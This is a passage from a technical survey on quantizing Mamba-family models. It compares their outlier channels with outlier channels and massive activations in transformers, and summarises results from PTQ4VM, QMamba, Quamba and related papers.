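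Round-to-nearest was the worst rule for the pure Mamba models and the best for the Granite models, at least over the first 512 generated tokens. It makes half as much squared error per write as the other rules when updates are larger than a step. In the 1B Granite model, it fell behind the Weyl dither after 2,000 to 2,500 tokens. In the 350M Granite model, it was still ahead after 4,096 tokens, but its lead had halved. In Falcon-H1 0.5B, a hybrid that runs attention and Mamba-2 side by side, it was worse from the start and ended with 47 times the Weyl dither's error. Khilar could not explain why it did better early on in the Granite models.

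The largest model in the main comparison has only about a billion parameters, but the problem also appears in larger models. According to Khilar, Nvidia found that storing the Mamba memory of Nemotron 3 Super in ordinary 16-bit numbers made its outputs up to 37% longer, and switched to stochastic rounding.

Quamba2 and SSDi8 both round their 8-bit recurrent state to the nearest level. Most of their accuracy tests score a given text instead of generating a long one. On these tests, Mamba-2's fast algorithm passes the state on only once per chunk, so the state is rounded far fewer times than when the model generates an answer token by token.

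## Quantizing vision Mamba models, where ranges also change with token position

A vision Mamba model cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, or token, and feeds the tokens to the scan in a fixed order. A 224 × 224 pixel image cut into 16 × 16 patches gives 196 tokens. Each token position always corresponds to the same place in the image, whereas a position in a text can hold any word. Activation ranges can therefore differ between positions in a regular way, as well as between channels.

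### Why position affects the range

In a single scan, each patch can draw only on the patches before it, so vision Mamba models scan the same picture several times. Vim scans from start to end and from end to start, then averages the outputs (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Mamba-R*). VMamba, which shrinks the picture in four stages, scans left to right, right to left, top to bottom and bottom to top. The variants LocalVim and LocalVMamba scan within small windows.

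In each scan, the hidden state starts at zero and builds up as patches arrive. For example, a state entry with $A = -1$, $\Delta = 0.01$ and a constant input that would eventually bring it to 1.0 reaches about 0.10 after 10 patches and 0.86 after 196. A quantization step that suits the last patch is therefore about nine times too coarse for the tenth.

Scanning in both directions evens this out. The tenth patch from the start is the 187th from the end, so the two scans average to 0.47 there and 0.63 in the middle of the sequence. But the averaging happens after the scans, so the memory inside each one still varies by the full amount.

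A range that depends on token position isn't, by itself, proof that the scan order caused it. Photographs tend to have their subject in the middle, and Vim adds a learned position vector to each patch. Either can also make the range vary with position.

### Three problems at the linear layers

In *PTQ4VM*, Cho, Lee and colleagues quantized only the linear layers of vision Mamba models. These layers took much of the running time and were easy to speed up with integer arithmetic. The scan was hard to speed up this way and very sensitive to rounding. Rounding only the memory of Vim-T to 8 bits, with one step size, cut its ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 6.8%. The paper found three problems with quantizing the linear layers.

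Activations in Vim-T vary with token position, and the differences between positions grow in the middle and later blocks. At the input to one of the last output projections, certain positions had similar activations for every image. Vim predicts the label from an extra class token, whose values are much smaller than those of the patch tokens. With one 8-bit step size per tensor, Vim-T scored 57.8%. Keeping only the class token in 16 bits raised this to 73.6%.

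A few channels held the largest values regardless of the input. For example, Xu and colleagues report that in the last block of Vim-B, the largest Vim model, two channels reached 14.9 and 13.6 at the input to the time-step projection, while the next largest reached 4.1. Pierro and Abreu's rule could have missed such a pair in Mamba-130m, whose time-step projection has the same number of inputs as Vim-B's.

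About 98% of the values lay in a very narrow range, but the tails extended past 10,000 in the Vim models and past 20,000 in Vim-B.

### Why per-token step sizes cannot fix an outlier channel

Because every image has the same number of patches, an engineer can fix a step size for each position in advance. Cho and colleagues call this per-token static quantization. If $\bar W$ and $\bar X$ are the integer weights and activations, output channel $j$ at token $t$ is

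$$Y_{jt} \approx s^W_j\, s^X_t \sum_c \bar W_{jc}\,\bar X_{ct}.$$

The token's step size $s^X_t$ comes out of the sum, which a step size for each input channel could not do.

This also explains the limit of the method. All channels of a token share one step, so a large channel still makes the grid coarse for its neighbours. Consider two tokens with three channels each, and suppose that smoothing divides channel 1 by 10:

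| 8-bit method | Step for token (100, 1, 0.5) | Step for token (10, 1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| One step for both tokens | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| One step per token | 0.79 | 0.079 |
| Smoothing, one step for both | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| Smoothing and one step per token | 0.079 | 0.0079 |

Giving each token its own step size helps only the second token. If channel 1 were at 100 in every token, this would not help at all.

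Cho and colleagues therefore combine the two, and tune them together in three stages:

1. Start each channel's smoothing factor from the ratio of its largest activation to its largest weight, using 256 calibration images.
2. Search a grid of step sizes for those that give the smallest rounding error in each layer. This also clips the long tails.
3. Keep the integer weights fixed and adjust the smoothing factors and step sizes by gradient descent, block by block, so that each block's output points in nearly the same direction as the original's.

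The whole conversion takes under 15 minutes on one GPU.

### Results by model and bit width

The scores are ImageNet accuracy in percent. "Plain" means a single step size per tensor, set from the minimum and maximum.

| Model | 16-bit | W8A8 plain | W8A8 PTQ4VM | W6A6 SmoothQuant | W6A6 PTQ4VM | W4A4 SmoothQuant | W4A4 PTQ4VM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vim-T | 76.1 | 57.8 | 75.8 | 54.5 | 73.9 | 0.1 | 56.4 |
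| Vim-S | 80.5 | 79.4 | 80.5 | 73.7 | 79.7 | 0.2 | 69.6 |
| Vim-B | 81.9 | 75.8 | 80.3 | 52.3 | 79.7 | 0.1 | 55.6 |
| VMamba-T | 82.6 | 82.6 | 82.6 | 81.8 | 82.4 | 1.7 | 80.6 |
| VMamba-S | 83.6 | 83.6 | 83.6 | 83.6 | 83.5 | 4.5 | 82.3 |
| VMamba-B | 83.9 | 83.6 | 83.9 | 83.3 | 83.8 | 1.2 | 82.8 |
| LocalVim-T with class token | 78.1 | 76.2 | 77.6 | 52.6 | 76.1 | 0.2 | 53.7 |
| LocalVim-T | 76.2 | 75.6 | 76.2 | 65.5 | 75.7 | 0.7 | 67.2 |
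| LocalVim-S | 81.1 | 80.9 | 81.1 | 69.7 | 80.3 | 0.6 | 68.4 |
| LocalVMamba-S | 83.7 | 83.5 | 83.7 | 81.9 | 83.4 | 12.0 | 81.2 |

PTQ4VM loses at most 2.2 points at 6 bits. At 4 bits, the Vim and LocalVim models lose 9 to 26 points, while the VMamba and LocalVMamba models lose 1 to 2.5. Cho and colleagues attribute VMamba's smaller activation ranges to its lack of a gate. A gate does multiply two activations, which can produce very large values, but the two families also differ in other ways, and no experiment adds or removes only the gate.

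Clipping gave the largest accuracy gain at 4 bits. On Vim-T, accuracy was 0.1% with smoothing alone, 5.4% with per-token steps added, 46.4% with clipping added, and 56.4% after joint tuning. On VMamba-T, the same four stages gave 1.7%, 19.8%, 73.3% and 80.6%. Per-token steps helped more at 6 bits on Vim-T, adding 17.1 points, probably because they give the small class token its own grid.

Recomputing each token's step for every image was more accurate than using fixed per-token steps on Vim-S at 4 bits (72.6% against 69.6%) and about as accurate on VMamba-S. It was also slower, running 1.37 times as fast as the 16-bit model on VMamba-T, compared with 1.77 times for fixed steps. On Vim-T it was slightly slower than the 16-bit model.

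Using fixed step sizes for each token requires all images to be the same size, so for object detection, where image sizes vary, Cho and colleagues cropped every image to 1280 × 800. *Post-Training Quantization for Vision Mamba with k-Scaled Quantization and Reparameterization* (Shi, Lo and colleagues, 2025) also scales the activations of linear and convolution layers token by token, and extends quantization to the memory.

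### Rounding the decays and the memory

*QMamba* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) rounded the scan's activations in Vim-S to 4 bits, one at a time. Accuracy fell by 66.8 points when the decay factors were rounded and by 62.2 points when the memory was, but only slightly for $B$, $C$, $\Delta$ and the scan input $x$. In language models, quantizing $x$ alone with a plain 8-bit step lowered LAMBADA scores by 6 to 19 points. The two tests are very different, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

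The decays are hard to round because most of them lie just below 1, where small differences matter. If they range from 0 to 1, a uniform 4-bit grid has a step of 0.067 and rounds a decay of 0.99 up to 1, so the slot never forgets anything. Li and colleagues instead round the logarithm of the part that the slot forgets:

$$q = \left\lfloor -\log_2(1-\bar A) \right\rceil, \qquad \hat{A} = 1 - 2^{-q}.$$

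Here $\bar A$ is the decay factor $e^{\Delta A}$. With 4 bits, the logarithmic quantizer can represent decays of 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on up to 0.99997. It rounds a decay of 0.99 to 0.992, which corresponds to $q = 7$. After 100 patches, a slot keeps 37% of its contents with the original decay, 46% with logarithmic quantization, and 100% with uniform quantization.

The format also takes little compute, because multiplying the memory by $1-2^{-q}$ only requires shifting a copy of it right by $q$ bits and subtracting that from the original. Li and colleagues use this quantizer only in layers where the median decay on the calibration images is above 0.9, and a uniform grid in the other layers.

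For the memory, they give each run of 10 consecutive patches its own step size. In Vim, the memory's range was larger at patch 120 than at patch 30, as one would expect from a memory that fills up. The table shows ImageNet accuracy with 6-bit weights and 4-bit activations. The baseline is QDrop, an existing method that tunes step sizes block by block.

| Method | Vim-S | Vim-B | VMamba-B |
|---|---|---|---|
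| Full precision | 81.6% | 81.9% | 83.9% |
| QDrop | 24.9% | 62.4% | 56.9% |
| With logarithmic decays | 38.3% | 63.9% | 58.8% |
| With time-grouped steps | 26.3% | 64.0% | 59.5% |
| With both | 45.9% | 65.3% | 60.0% |

The 21-point gain that the paper highlights comes from Vim-S. The other two models gain about 3 points and remain 17 to 24 points below full precision. Sharing a step size across each group of 10 patches worked better than giving every patch its own (65.3% against 63.8% on Vim-B). One likely reason is that each step size is tuned on less data when it covers only one patch.

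### Outlier channels that change from patch to patch

*OuroMamba* (Ramachandran, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the outlier channels in vision Mamba change from patch to patch. In layer 3 of Vim-T, different channels stood out at patches 0 and 130 in plots of the decay $\bar A$ and the scaled write strength $\bar B = \Delta B$. The channels share $B$, so $\bar B$ differs between them only through $\Delta$, which changes with each patch. The decays also depend on $\Delta$, but they never exceed 1, so an outlier there can't be a huge value like those at the output projection. These results are compatible with the fixed outlier channels in PTQ4VM, which are at the linear layers.

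Two patches in one layer are also a small sample. Ramachandran and colleagues contrast their result with vision transformers, where they say outlier channels follow a fixed pattern. However, *ADFQ-ViT* (2024) reports irregular outliers in many layers of vision transformers.

The method finds the outliers while the model runs. It lists any channel whose values exceed a threshold and uses 8 bits for the listed channels and 4 for the rest. It clears the list every 10 patches so that channels that are no longer large don't accumulate. Outliers made up 1.3% of the activations in Vim-B and 4.3% in VMamba-B.

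With 4-bit weights and activations, Vim-B scored 77.3%, against 55.6% with PTQ4VM. On VMamba-B, Ramachandran and colleagues report 78.9% for their method and 75.7% for PTQ4VM, but Cho and colleagues, who developed PTQ4VM, report 82.8% for it on the same model. The methods also quantize different parts of the model, since PTQ4VM leaves the scan unquantized, so we can't tell from these results which handles outliers better.

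### A vision model without a scan order

Visual state-space duality (VSSD) is a family of vision models built on the ideas of Mamba-2. Its computation is non-causal, so a patch can draw on the whole image and not only on patches earlier in a sequence. It therefore offers a partial test of whether the scan order causes the uneven ranges.

Lim and Yim (2026), in *Channel-Wise and Token-Aware Post-Training Quantization for Visual State Space Duality*, still found both kinds of unevenness in the smallest model, VSSD-Tiny. A few channels had much larger average magnitudes than the rest, and a few token positions had sharp peaks. Lim and Yim show one layer for each pattern and average over a batch of images, so a position could peak because its values are large in every image or because they are extreme in a few.

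Quantizing the activations caused almost all of the drop in accuracy. VSSD-Tiny scored 83.7% in full precision, 83.0% with 4-bit weights alone, and 2.4% with 4-bit activations alone.

Lim and Yim clip each channel to its own lower and upper limits, then round the whole tensor with a single step size that is the same for every token position. They choose the limits that change the layer's output least, measuring the error relative to the size of each token's output so that the tokens with the largest outputs don't dominate the choice.

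| Model | Full precision | W4A4, no clipping | W4A4, fixed channel limits | W4A4, PTQ4VM | W4A4, tuned channel limits | W4A3, PTQ4VM | W4A3, tuned channel limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSSD-Tiny | 83.7% | 2.0% | 32.2% | 81.0% | 81.1% | 6.8% | 47.0% |
| VSSD-Small | 84.6% | 0.6% | 17.9% | 82.3% | 83.2% | 4.7% | 41.0% |
| VSSD-Base | 85.4% | 0.1% | 60.7% | 84.2% | 84.8% | 5.5% | 76.9% |

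The tuned limits are barely better than PTQ4VM at 4 bits but far better at 3 bits. Clipping alone raises VSSD-Base's accuracy from 0.1% to 84.8%, so the limits must cut the largest values substantially. Accuracy evidently depends much less on the size of those values than on fine detail in the other channels.

### What applies to language models

The channel outliers and long tails also appear in language models, and clipping helps in both kinds of model. Decays near 1 also occur in both, because they follow from small values of $\Delta$, so the logarithmic quantizer would suit a Mamba-1 language model. Mamba-2 needs it less, since keeping its few decays per token in 16 bits adds little overhead.

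Fixed step sizes for each position don't transfer to language models, because texts vary in length and the word at a given position changes from text to text. Time-grouped step sizes for the memory might help at the start of a text, while slots are filling. With $\Delta = 0.01$ and $A = -1$, a slot reaches 98% of its final value after 400 tokens, and from then on its range depends on the text, not the position. These language models also have no equivalent of the class token.

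### Do high-norm background tokens coincide with the outlier channels?

Some patch tokens in vision Mamba have far larger norms (vector lengths) than the rest, often in empty background such as sky. Wang and colleagues found that the average norm of these tokens in Vim passed 4,000 by layer 23, compared with norms below 100 in early layers. They occur even in the smallest Vim model. They also hold information about the whole image. Vim-B reached 81.0% accuracy when averaging only the 5% of tokens with the highest norms, compared with 81.1% for all tokens and 79.3% for the 80% with the lowest norms.

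*Norm or Direction?* (Yu and Park, 2026) reports that VMamba behaves differently. Its highest-norm tokens also lie in the background, but the norms form one smooth hump without a separate group of outliers, and the highest-norm tokens are not the most useful for classification. When Yu and Park removed the scan and retrained the model, the background tokens still had high norms, so the scan can't be the only cause.

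There seems to be no published test of whether these tokens owe their length to the outlier channels. The norm alone can't show it. A vector of 768 channels with a norm of 4,000 could hold about 144 in every channel, or 4,000 in one and almost nothing elsewhere. The direct measurement is the share of each token's squared norm that lies in the outlier channels $O$:

$$f_t = \frac{\sum_{c \in O} v_t[c]^2}{\sum_c v_t[c]^2}.$$

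If the share is near 1 in the long tokens and much lower in the others, the two phenomena largely coincide. To explain the long tokens, a channel would have to be larger in the background patches than elsewhere, because a channel with the same large value in every token lengthens them all alike.

Work on vision transformers suggests a second test. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found extreme values in these models on patches that differ from image to image. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traced high-norm tokens to particular neurons and removed those tokens by editing the neurons' activations. Making the same edit in Vim and measuring the channel maxima again would show whether the outlier channels disappear along with the high-norm tokens.

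## Comparing Mamba's outliers with massive activations in transformers

Quantization researchers give different answers about whether Mamba has the same outliers as transformers. Pierro and Abreu report "the same pattern of outlier channels". In the Quamba paper, Chiang and colleagues report that the scan output has large outliers and the attention output has none. The two claims are compatible, because transformers have two kinds of extreme value and the two groups looked at different tensors.

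### Channels that are large at most tokens

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, studied the first kind in BERT, a family of transformers that fill in masked words. They searched the weights, not the activations. Each BERT layer ends with a normalization that multiplies every channel by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. They flagged a channel if both its scale and its offset were at least three standard deviations from the layer's mean in at least half of the layers. They loosened this rule for two of their six models. In BERT-base, the rule flags two of the 768 channels, 308 and 381. Up to 95% of the tokens in a sample of Wikipedia text had abnormally large values in the flagged channels.

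They then set the scale and offset of those channels to zero in every layer, which zeroes the channels in each layer's output. The table shows the loss, or average error in predicting masked words.

| Model | Channels zeroed | Original loss | Random channels zeroed | Outlier channels zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 2 | 2.26 | 2.28 | 2.93 |
| BERT-medium | 2 | 2.00 | 2.04 | 3.21 |
| BERT-base | 2 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
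| BERT-large | 3 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 5.49 |
| Multilingual BERT | 3 | 1.93 | 1.96 | 6.92 |
| RoBERTa | 2 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 |

The random channels served as a control, which Pierro and Abreu's test on Mamba lacked. GPT-2, which predicts the next word as Mamba does, was more robust. Zeroing its most important channel raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, but zeroing six channels together multiplied its perplexity by more than 300.

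The damage depends on the same channel being large in layer after layer, as well as on the size of the individual weights. When Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the 24 largest offsets in BERT-base, wherever they occurred, along with the matching scales, the loss rose to 3.42. Zeroing the same number of weights in channels 308 and 381 raised it to 4.53.

Training can also make up for the missing channels. Zeroing both channels in an already fine-tuned BERT-base lowered its scores on nine language test sets by 8.6 to 44.1 points. When Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the channels first and fine-tuned afterwards, the scores fell by only 0.7 to 2.9 points.

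In *LLM.int8()* (2022), Dettmers and colleagues defined outlier channels by their activations instead. They found 8-bit rounding stopped harming perplexity if they excluded every channel with a magnitude of 6 or more. *LLM.int8()* counts a channel as an outlier if it reaches that size in at least 25% of layers and at 6% or more of token positions. They chose both percentages so that their smallest model, with 125 million parameters, would have exactly one outlier channel. In large models, a channel was an outlier in most layers or in none.

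A cutoff of 6 would need adjusting for Mamba. Scan input values stay below 10, while some scan output values exceed 100, so the same cutoff would be strict for the input and lenient for the output.

### Single values that barely change

Massive activations are the second kind of outlier. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun and colleagues call a value in the residual stream massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, a short sentence produces about 40,000 values at a middle layer, with a median magnitude of 0.2. At most four are massive, and the largest is about 2,600. The massive values always appear in channels 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break.

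Transformers differ in which tokens carry massive activations. In LLaMA2-13B only the first token carries them, while in Mixtral-8x7B punctuation and words such as "and" and "of" do too. In LLaMA2-7B the values appear suddenly after the second layer and stay almost constant until layer 30.

Their values also barely depend on the text. Over 100 sequences, the largest value in LLaMA2-13B averaged −1,277.5 with a standard deviation of 14.6, about 1% of the mean. To test whether the models use anything beyond this constant level, Sun and colleagues overwrote the massive activations once, at the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the model run normally.

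| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Perplexity is measured on WikiText, and accuracy is averaged over five multiple-choice tasks where guessing would score 40%. Zeroing at most four values leaves LLaMA2-7B no better than chance, but replacing them with fixed numbers changes nothing. Zeroing the same number of median-sized values also does no harm. So the models need these large values to be present but don't use them to carry information about the text.

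Sun and colleagues then applied the *LLM.int8()* definition to both models and found 10 outlier channels in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which had massive activations. A spike at one or two of 4,096 tokens is far below the definition's 6% requirement, so the result means that the channels with spikes are unremarkable at other tokens. By contrast, the image transformer MAE has no massive activations but has one channel, number 927, that is large at every token.

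The two kinds of channel are harder to distinguish by searching the weights. Earlier researchers had found an outlier normalization weight in LLaMA2-13B, and Sun and colleagues point out that its channel, 2100, is one of the two with massive activations. A search like the one in *BERT Busters* could therefore find channels of either kind.

### Attention sinks

Massive activations occur together with attention sinks, which are tokens that, whatever their content, receive most of the attention from all later tokens. The best-known sink is the first token. In LLaMA2-7B, the full stop also becomes a sink, and from layer 3 on, right after the massive activations appear, attention concentrates on exactly the tokens that have them.

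Normalization is probably part of the reason. Suppose a token's vector has 4,096 channels, two of which hold 2,600 and −1,500, while the others hold values around 0.2. Its root mean square is about 47, so RMSNorm turns the two large values into 55 and −32 and shrinks the rest to about 0.004. The attention layer then receives nearly the same vector, dominated by those two channels, whatever the token meant, and the keys and values computed from it are nearly constant too.

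Attention weights are positive and sum to 1, so a head must always retrieve something. If most of the weight falls on a sink, the head adds an almost constant vector to every token. Sun and colleagues isolated this contribution in LLaMA2-7B and found it nearly identical across tokens and similar across texts. They conclude that massive activations act as a bias, a constant that a layer adds regardless of its input.

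Sun and colleagues tested this by training three versions of GPT-2: a standard one, one with an extra sink token at the start, and one in which each attention head had its own learned key and value, which gave it a constant to attend to. All three performed equally well, but only the third had no massive activations. Its largest values grew gradually with depth instead of jumping. The test used only a small GPT-2, so it doesn't show whether large models would behave the same way.

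Extra tokens can serve the same purpose in image transformers. In the largest DINOv2 model trained with registers (learned tokens that don't correspond to any patch), the massive activations appeared in one register and in no patches. Replacing all register values at every layer with their averages over 10,000 training images left accuracy unchanged at 87.0%.

The high-norm background tokens in Vim seem different because they hold information about the whole image, which constant vectors could not. One or two of their channels might still be constant, with the information in the others.

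### Causes and remedies since 2025

Sun and colleagues showed at which layer massive activations appear but not what triggers them. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace them to one channel in the input to a particular feed-forward layer, at a position that is fixed for a given model. If the channel's value at a token is large enough (or, in some models, small enough), the layer's output has massive activations.

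Their theoretical account is that the output then approaches a quadratic expression that mixes a few columns of the layer's last weight matrix, and those columns already have the shape of massive activations. The arithmetic is easy to follow for a gated layer like Llama's, which computes

$$\mathrm{FF}(v) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}v)\odot W_{\text{up}}v\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Suppose one input channel has the value $m$ and dwarfs all the others. Write $g$ and $w$ for that channel's columns in $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, and $d_i$ for column $i$ of $W_{\text{down}}$. For large positive $m$, SiLU passes the positive entries almost unchanged and removes the negative ones, so

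$$\mathrm{FF}(v) \approx m^2 \sum_{i:\,g_i>0} g_i\,w_i\,d_i.$$

Doubling $m$ quadruples the output, and its direction doesn't depend on the rest of the token.

A Mamba block also multiplies two quantities that grow with its input, $y$ and $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)$. In Mamba-1, $B$ and $C$ grow with the input as well, so the output could rise even faster than the square of the input. This makes sudden spikes possible in Mamba but doesn't show that they occur, and none of the Mamba studies described so far looked for a channel that triggers them.

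Massive activations can also break a model before it is quantized to 8 bits. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that in Gemma-3 they exceeded 65,536, roughly the largest number the usual 16-bit format can hold, and became infinities. The overflow came from successive normalizations, the last of which produced excessively large values.

Another approach is to change how layers add to the residual stream. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Gate Residuals*, keep several parallel streams and update each one as a weighted average,

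$$s' = (1-\beta)\,s + \beta\,F,$$

where $F$ is the layer's output and $\beta$ is a learned gate between 0 and 1. An average can't be longer than the longer of its two inputs, so the stream can't keep growing with depth. In transformers of 120 to 770 million parameters, this design had lower loss than the ordinary residual stream (2.586 against 2.621 in the largest).

Zheng and colleagues say that it mitigates "massive activation", but they use the term for growth of the whole vector with depth. The bound still allows a vector as long as the largest output of any single layer, and Sun and colleagues saw massive activations emerge within a single layer. The gates would at least make a massive activation fade. At a starting gate of about 0.05, it would lose about 5% at every later update, whereas in LLaMA2-7B it lasts for 28 layers. Zheng and colleagues plot the size of each block's output,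 which can't show whether a few extreme values remain. Among the designs here, only the GPT-2 with a learned key and value has passed a direct check for massive activations.

### What the two Mamba papers compared

Section M of the Quamba paper makes two comparisons with transformers. In the first, Chiang and colleagues rounded individual tensors to 8 bits and measured LAMBADA accuracy in Mamba-2.8B and in two transformers of similar size, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 3.2 3B. In Mamba, rounding the scan input and the scan output did the most harm. In the transformers, rounding the input, queries, keys, values and output of attention did little harm, but rounding $h_d$, a tensor inside the feed-forward layers, did much more.

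The second comparison uses activation plots from the last layers of Mamba-2.8B and Llama 3.2 3B for the same single test sample. Mamba's scan output has outliers. Llama's attention output is smooth, and its outliers appear in $h_d$.

Comparing the last layers makes the architectures look more different, because massive activations in transformers shrink in the last few layers, while the outliers in Mamba's scan output grow towards the end of the model. The plots also leave out the residual stream, where Sun and colleagues found massive activations. So Section M is good evidence that the attention output is smoother than the scan output in these two layers, but weak evidence about outliers in the two architectures overall.

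There is a structural reason to expect the contrast, though. An attention head's output is an average of value vectors with weights that sum to 1, so no channel can exceed the largest value it averages over. Mamba's scan sums weighted inputs with no such limit, and a steady input can build up over many tokens.

The comparison also depends on which transformer tensor is matched to Mamba's scan output $y$. A transformer block mixes tokens in the attention layer, then widens and gates the vector in a separate feed-forward layer. A Mamba block does both in one pass, so $y$ is both the token mixer's output and one factor of the gated product that enters the last projection. By function, $y$ corresponds to the attention output, which is smooth, but by position before the last projection, the gated $y$ corresponds to the feed-forward layer's $h_d$, which has outliers. Section J of the Quamba paper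 says that the scan output's outliers resemble those in transformers, although the introduction calls the patterns distinct.

Pierro and Abreu made a different comparison. They did not measure the scan output before the gate, and they relied on earlier papers for transformer results instead of running a transformer. Mamba's outliers are most like those of transformers in the residual stream, where both mostly stay in the same channels from layer to layer.

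Channel maxima can't tell which kind of transformer outlier this resembles, and zeroing the whole channel, as they did, removes either kind.

### The same method on models of the same size

Quamba's appendix contains a better-matched test of how much the outliers matter in practice. Chiang and colleagues applied 8-bit SmoothQuant to Pythia and Mamba models of two sizes and tested both on the same tasks.

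| Model | Six-task average, 16-bit | Six-task average, SmoothQuant | WikiText-2 perplexity, 16-bit | WikiText-2 perplexity, SmoothQuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 53.6% | 43.1% | 15.14 | 38.24 |
| Mamba-1.4B | 59.7% | 55.1% | 10.75 | 14.23 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 58.4% | 56.5% | 12.68 | 14.03 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 63.1% | 57.3% | 9.45 | 13.59 |

Mamba loses three times as many points as Pythia at 2.8 billion parameters, but fewer than half as many at 1.4 billion. SmoothQuant's fixed factors should work best where the same channels stay large, but the results don't show a consistent advantage for either architecture. The loss also differs more between the two Pythia models than between Mamba and Pythia at either size.

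The gap is clearer at very low precision. With 2-bit weights and 16-bit activations, perplexity rose by 2% for Llama-2-7B and by 34% for Mamba-2.8B. Activation outliers can't fully explain this difference, because the activations keep their precision. The Llama model is also two and a half times as large, which may make it easier to compress.

### Smaller activations and concentrated influence

Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, compared Mamba-130M with GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter transformer. They rewrote the scan as a table of weights from earlier tokens to later ones, similar to an attention pattern, and used it to average the hidden states over a text. Each "activation subspace" seems to be one coordinate of the resulting vector, since they count 768 subspaces and Mamba-130M's residual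 stream is 768 wide.

These coordinates had much smaller average activations in Mamba than in GPT-2. The cumulative effect on the output was similar in the two models, but it was more concentrated in a small set of coordinates in Mamba.

A small average is compatible with the large outliers in the Quamba paper. A vector with one channel at 100 and 1,023 channels at 0.1 has an average of about 0.2, well below that of a vector with 1 in every channel. We therefore can't tell from the study which model has more extreme values.

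Sunku Mohan and colleagues also argue mathematically that Mamba's outputs must be smaller, because attention weights sum to 1, whereas the scan's weights are individually small and decay with distance. But the size of the output depends on the sum of the scan's weights over all earlier tokens. The paper gives typical sizes of 0.1 to 1 for $B$ and $C$. With $\Delta = 0.01$ and $A$ at its starting values, a steady input then produces an output between 0.035 and 3.5 times its size. At the upper end the scan amplifies its input, so the argument doesn't hold in general.

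The evidence for concentration is also mixed. At layer 20, which they identify as a bottleneck, they zeroed 668 of the 768 coordinates one at a time and measured how often the model's top guess for the next token was right. Accuracy fell by at least 2% for 435 of them, more than half of all 768, so the effect is not limited to a few coordinates. Both findings can hold if many coordinates matter a little and a small number matter a lot.

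In another test, they removed coordinates tied to factual knowledge. Mamba's perplexity rose on all nine kinds of factual question, by 46% to 475%, while GPT-2's fell on seven of them. The paper's headline figure of a 394.1% rise covers only questions about a programme's original television network. Mamba's average rise over all nine kinds is about 198%.

Sunku Mohan and colleagues also estimate that small changes to the hidden states affect Mamba more than GPT-2, with average gradient sensitivities of 75.7 and 17.6. None of these tests measures the outlier channels separately. GPT-2 is also an awkward baseline because they describe it as trained on WikiText-2, a far smaller dataset than Mamba-130M's.

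### Would Mamba have attention sinks?

Mamba has no softmax, so the scan's weights don't have to sum to 1, and the gate can be close to zero when there is nothing to retrieve for a token. The map that produces $\Delta$ also has a learned offset for each channel. If the explanation by Sun and colleagues is right, Mamba therefore has less need for a sink than attention does.

A first-token sink would also be harder to sustain in Mamba than in a transformer. Attention can read the first token at full strength from any distance, but in Mamba's scan the token's contribution decays at every step. With $A = -1$ and $\Delta = 0.001$, a slot still holds 37% of that contribution after 1,000 tokens. With $\Delta = 0.01$, it holds 0.005%. A lasting sink would need slots with very slow decay, or later tokens that keep $\Delta$ small.

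The token-by-token weights in the subspace study could reveal a sink, which would appear as one early token with large weights on all later tokens. None of the Mamba studies discussed here reports such a token in a language model or applies the definition of massive activations to the residual stream. The scan output exceeds 100, which meets one of the definition's two conditions, but the box plots don't establish that those values are 1,000 times the median.

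Hybrid models are the most likely to have both Mamba's outlier channels and massive activations. Their attention layers have the same constraint as a transformer's, and any massive activations those layers rely on would be in the residual stream, which the Mamba blocks also read.

### A matched comparison

A fair test would use Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B, which have the same size and the same training text, and treat them identically:

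1. Record the residual stream after every block, the output of the token mixer (attention or scan), and the vector that enters each block's last projection.
2. For each channel, record the median, the maximum and the persistence across tokens.
3. Set the flagged values to zero, then to their mean, and as a control zero the same number of ordinary values.

When an experimenter replaces an outlier channel's values with their mean, the right mean depends on the kind of outlier. If a channel holds 2,600 at the first of 4,096 tokens and almost nothing elsewhere, its average over tokens is about 0.6. Writing 0.6 at every token would destroy the spike, and the model would fail as badly as if the spike had been set to zero. The experimenter should average the first token's value over many texts for spikes like this one, and average over tokens for steady channels.

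Setting Mamba's outliers to their mean is the most informative missing experiment, because it would show whether they are constants, like massive activations.

In the table, "not reported" marks a cell for which none of the studies discussed here gives a measurement.

| | Transformer outlier channels | Transformer massive activations | Mamba residual-stream outliers | Mamba scan-output outliers |
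|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site | layer outputs | residual stream | input to the input projection | $y$, before the gate |
| Size | 6 or more (*LLM.int8()*) | over 100 and about 1,000 times the median | beyond six standard deviations | 100 or more; ratio to median not reported |
| Same channels in each layer | yes, in most layers | yes, from layer 2 to 30 in LLaMA2-7B | mostly | does not apply, since blocks don't share inner channels |
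| Share of tokens | up to 95% in BERT (Kovaleva and colleagues) | one or a few tokens | not reported | same channel order across tokens in Mamba2-8B's last block; not reported for Mamba-1 |
| Kind of token | nearly all | first token, punctuation, some function words | not reported | not reported |
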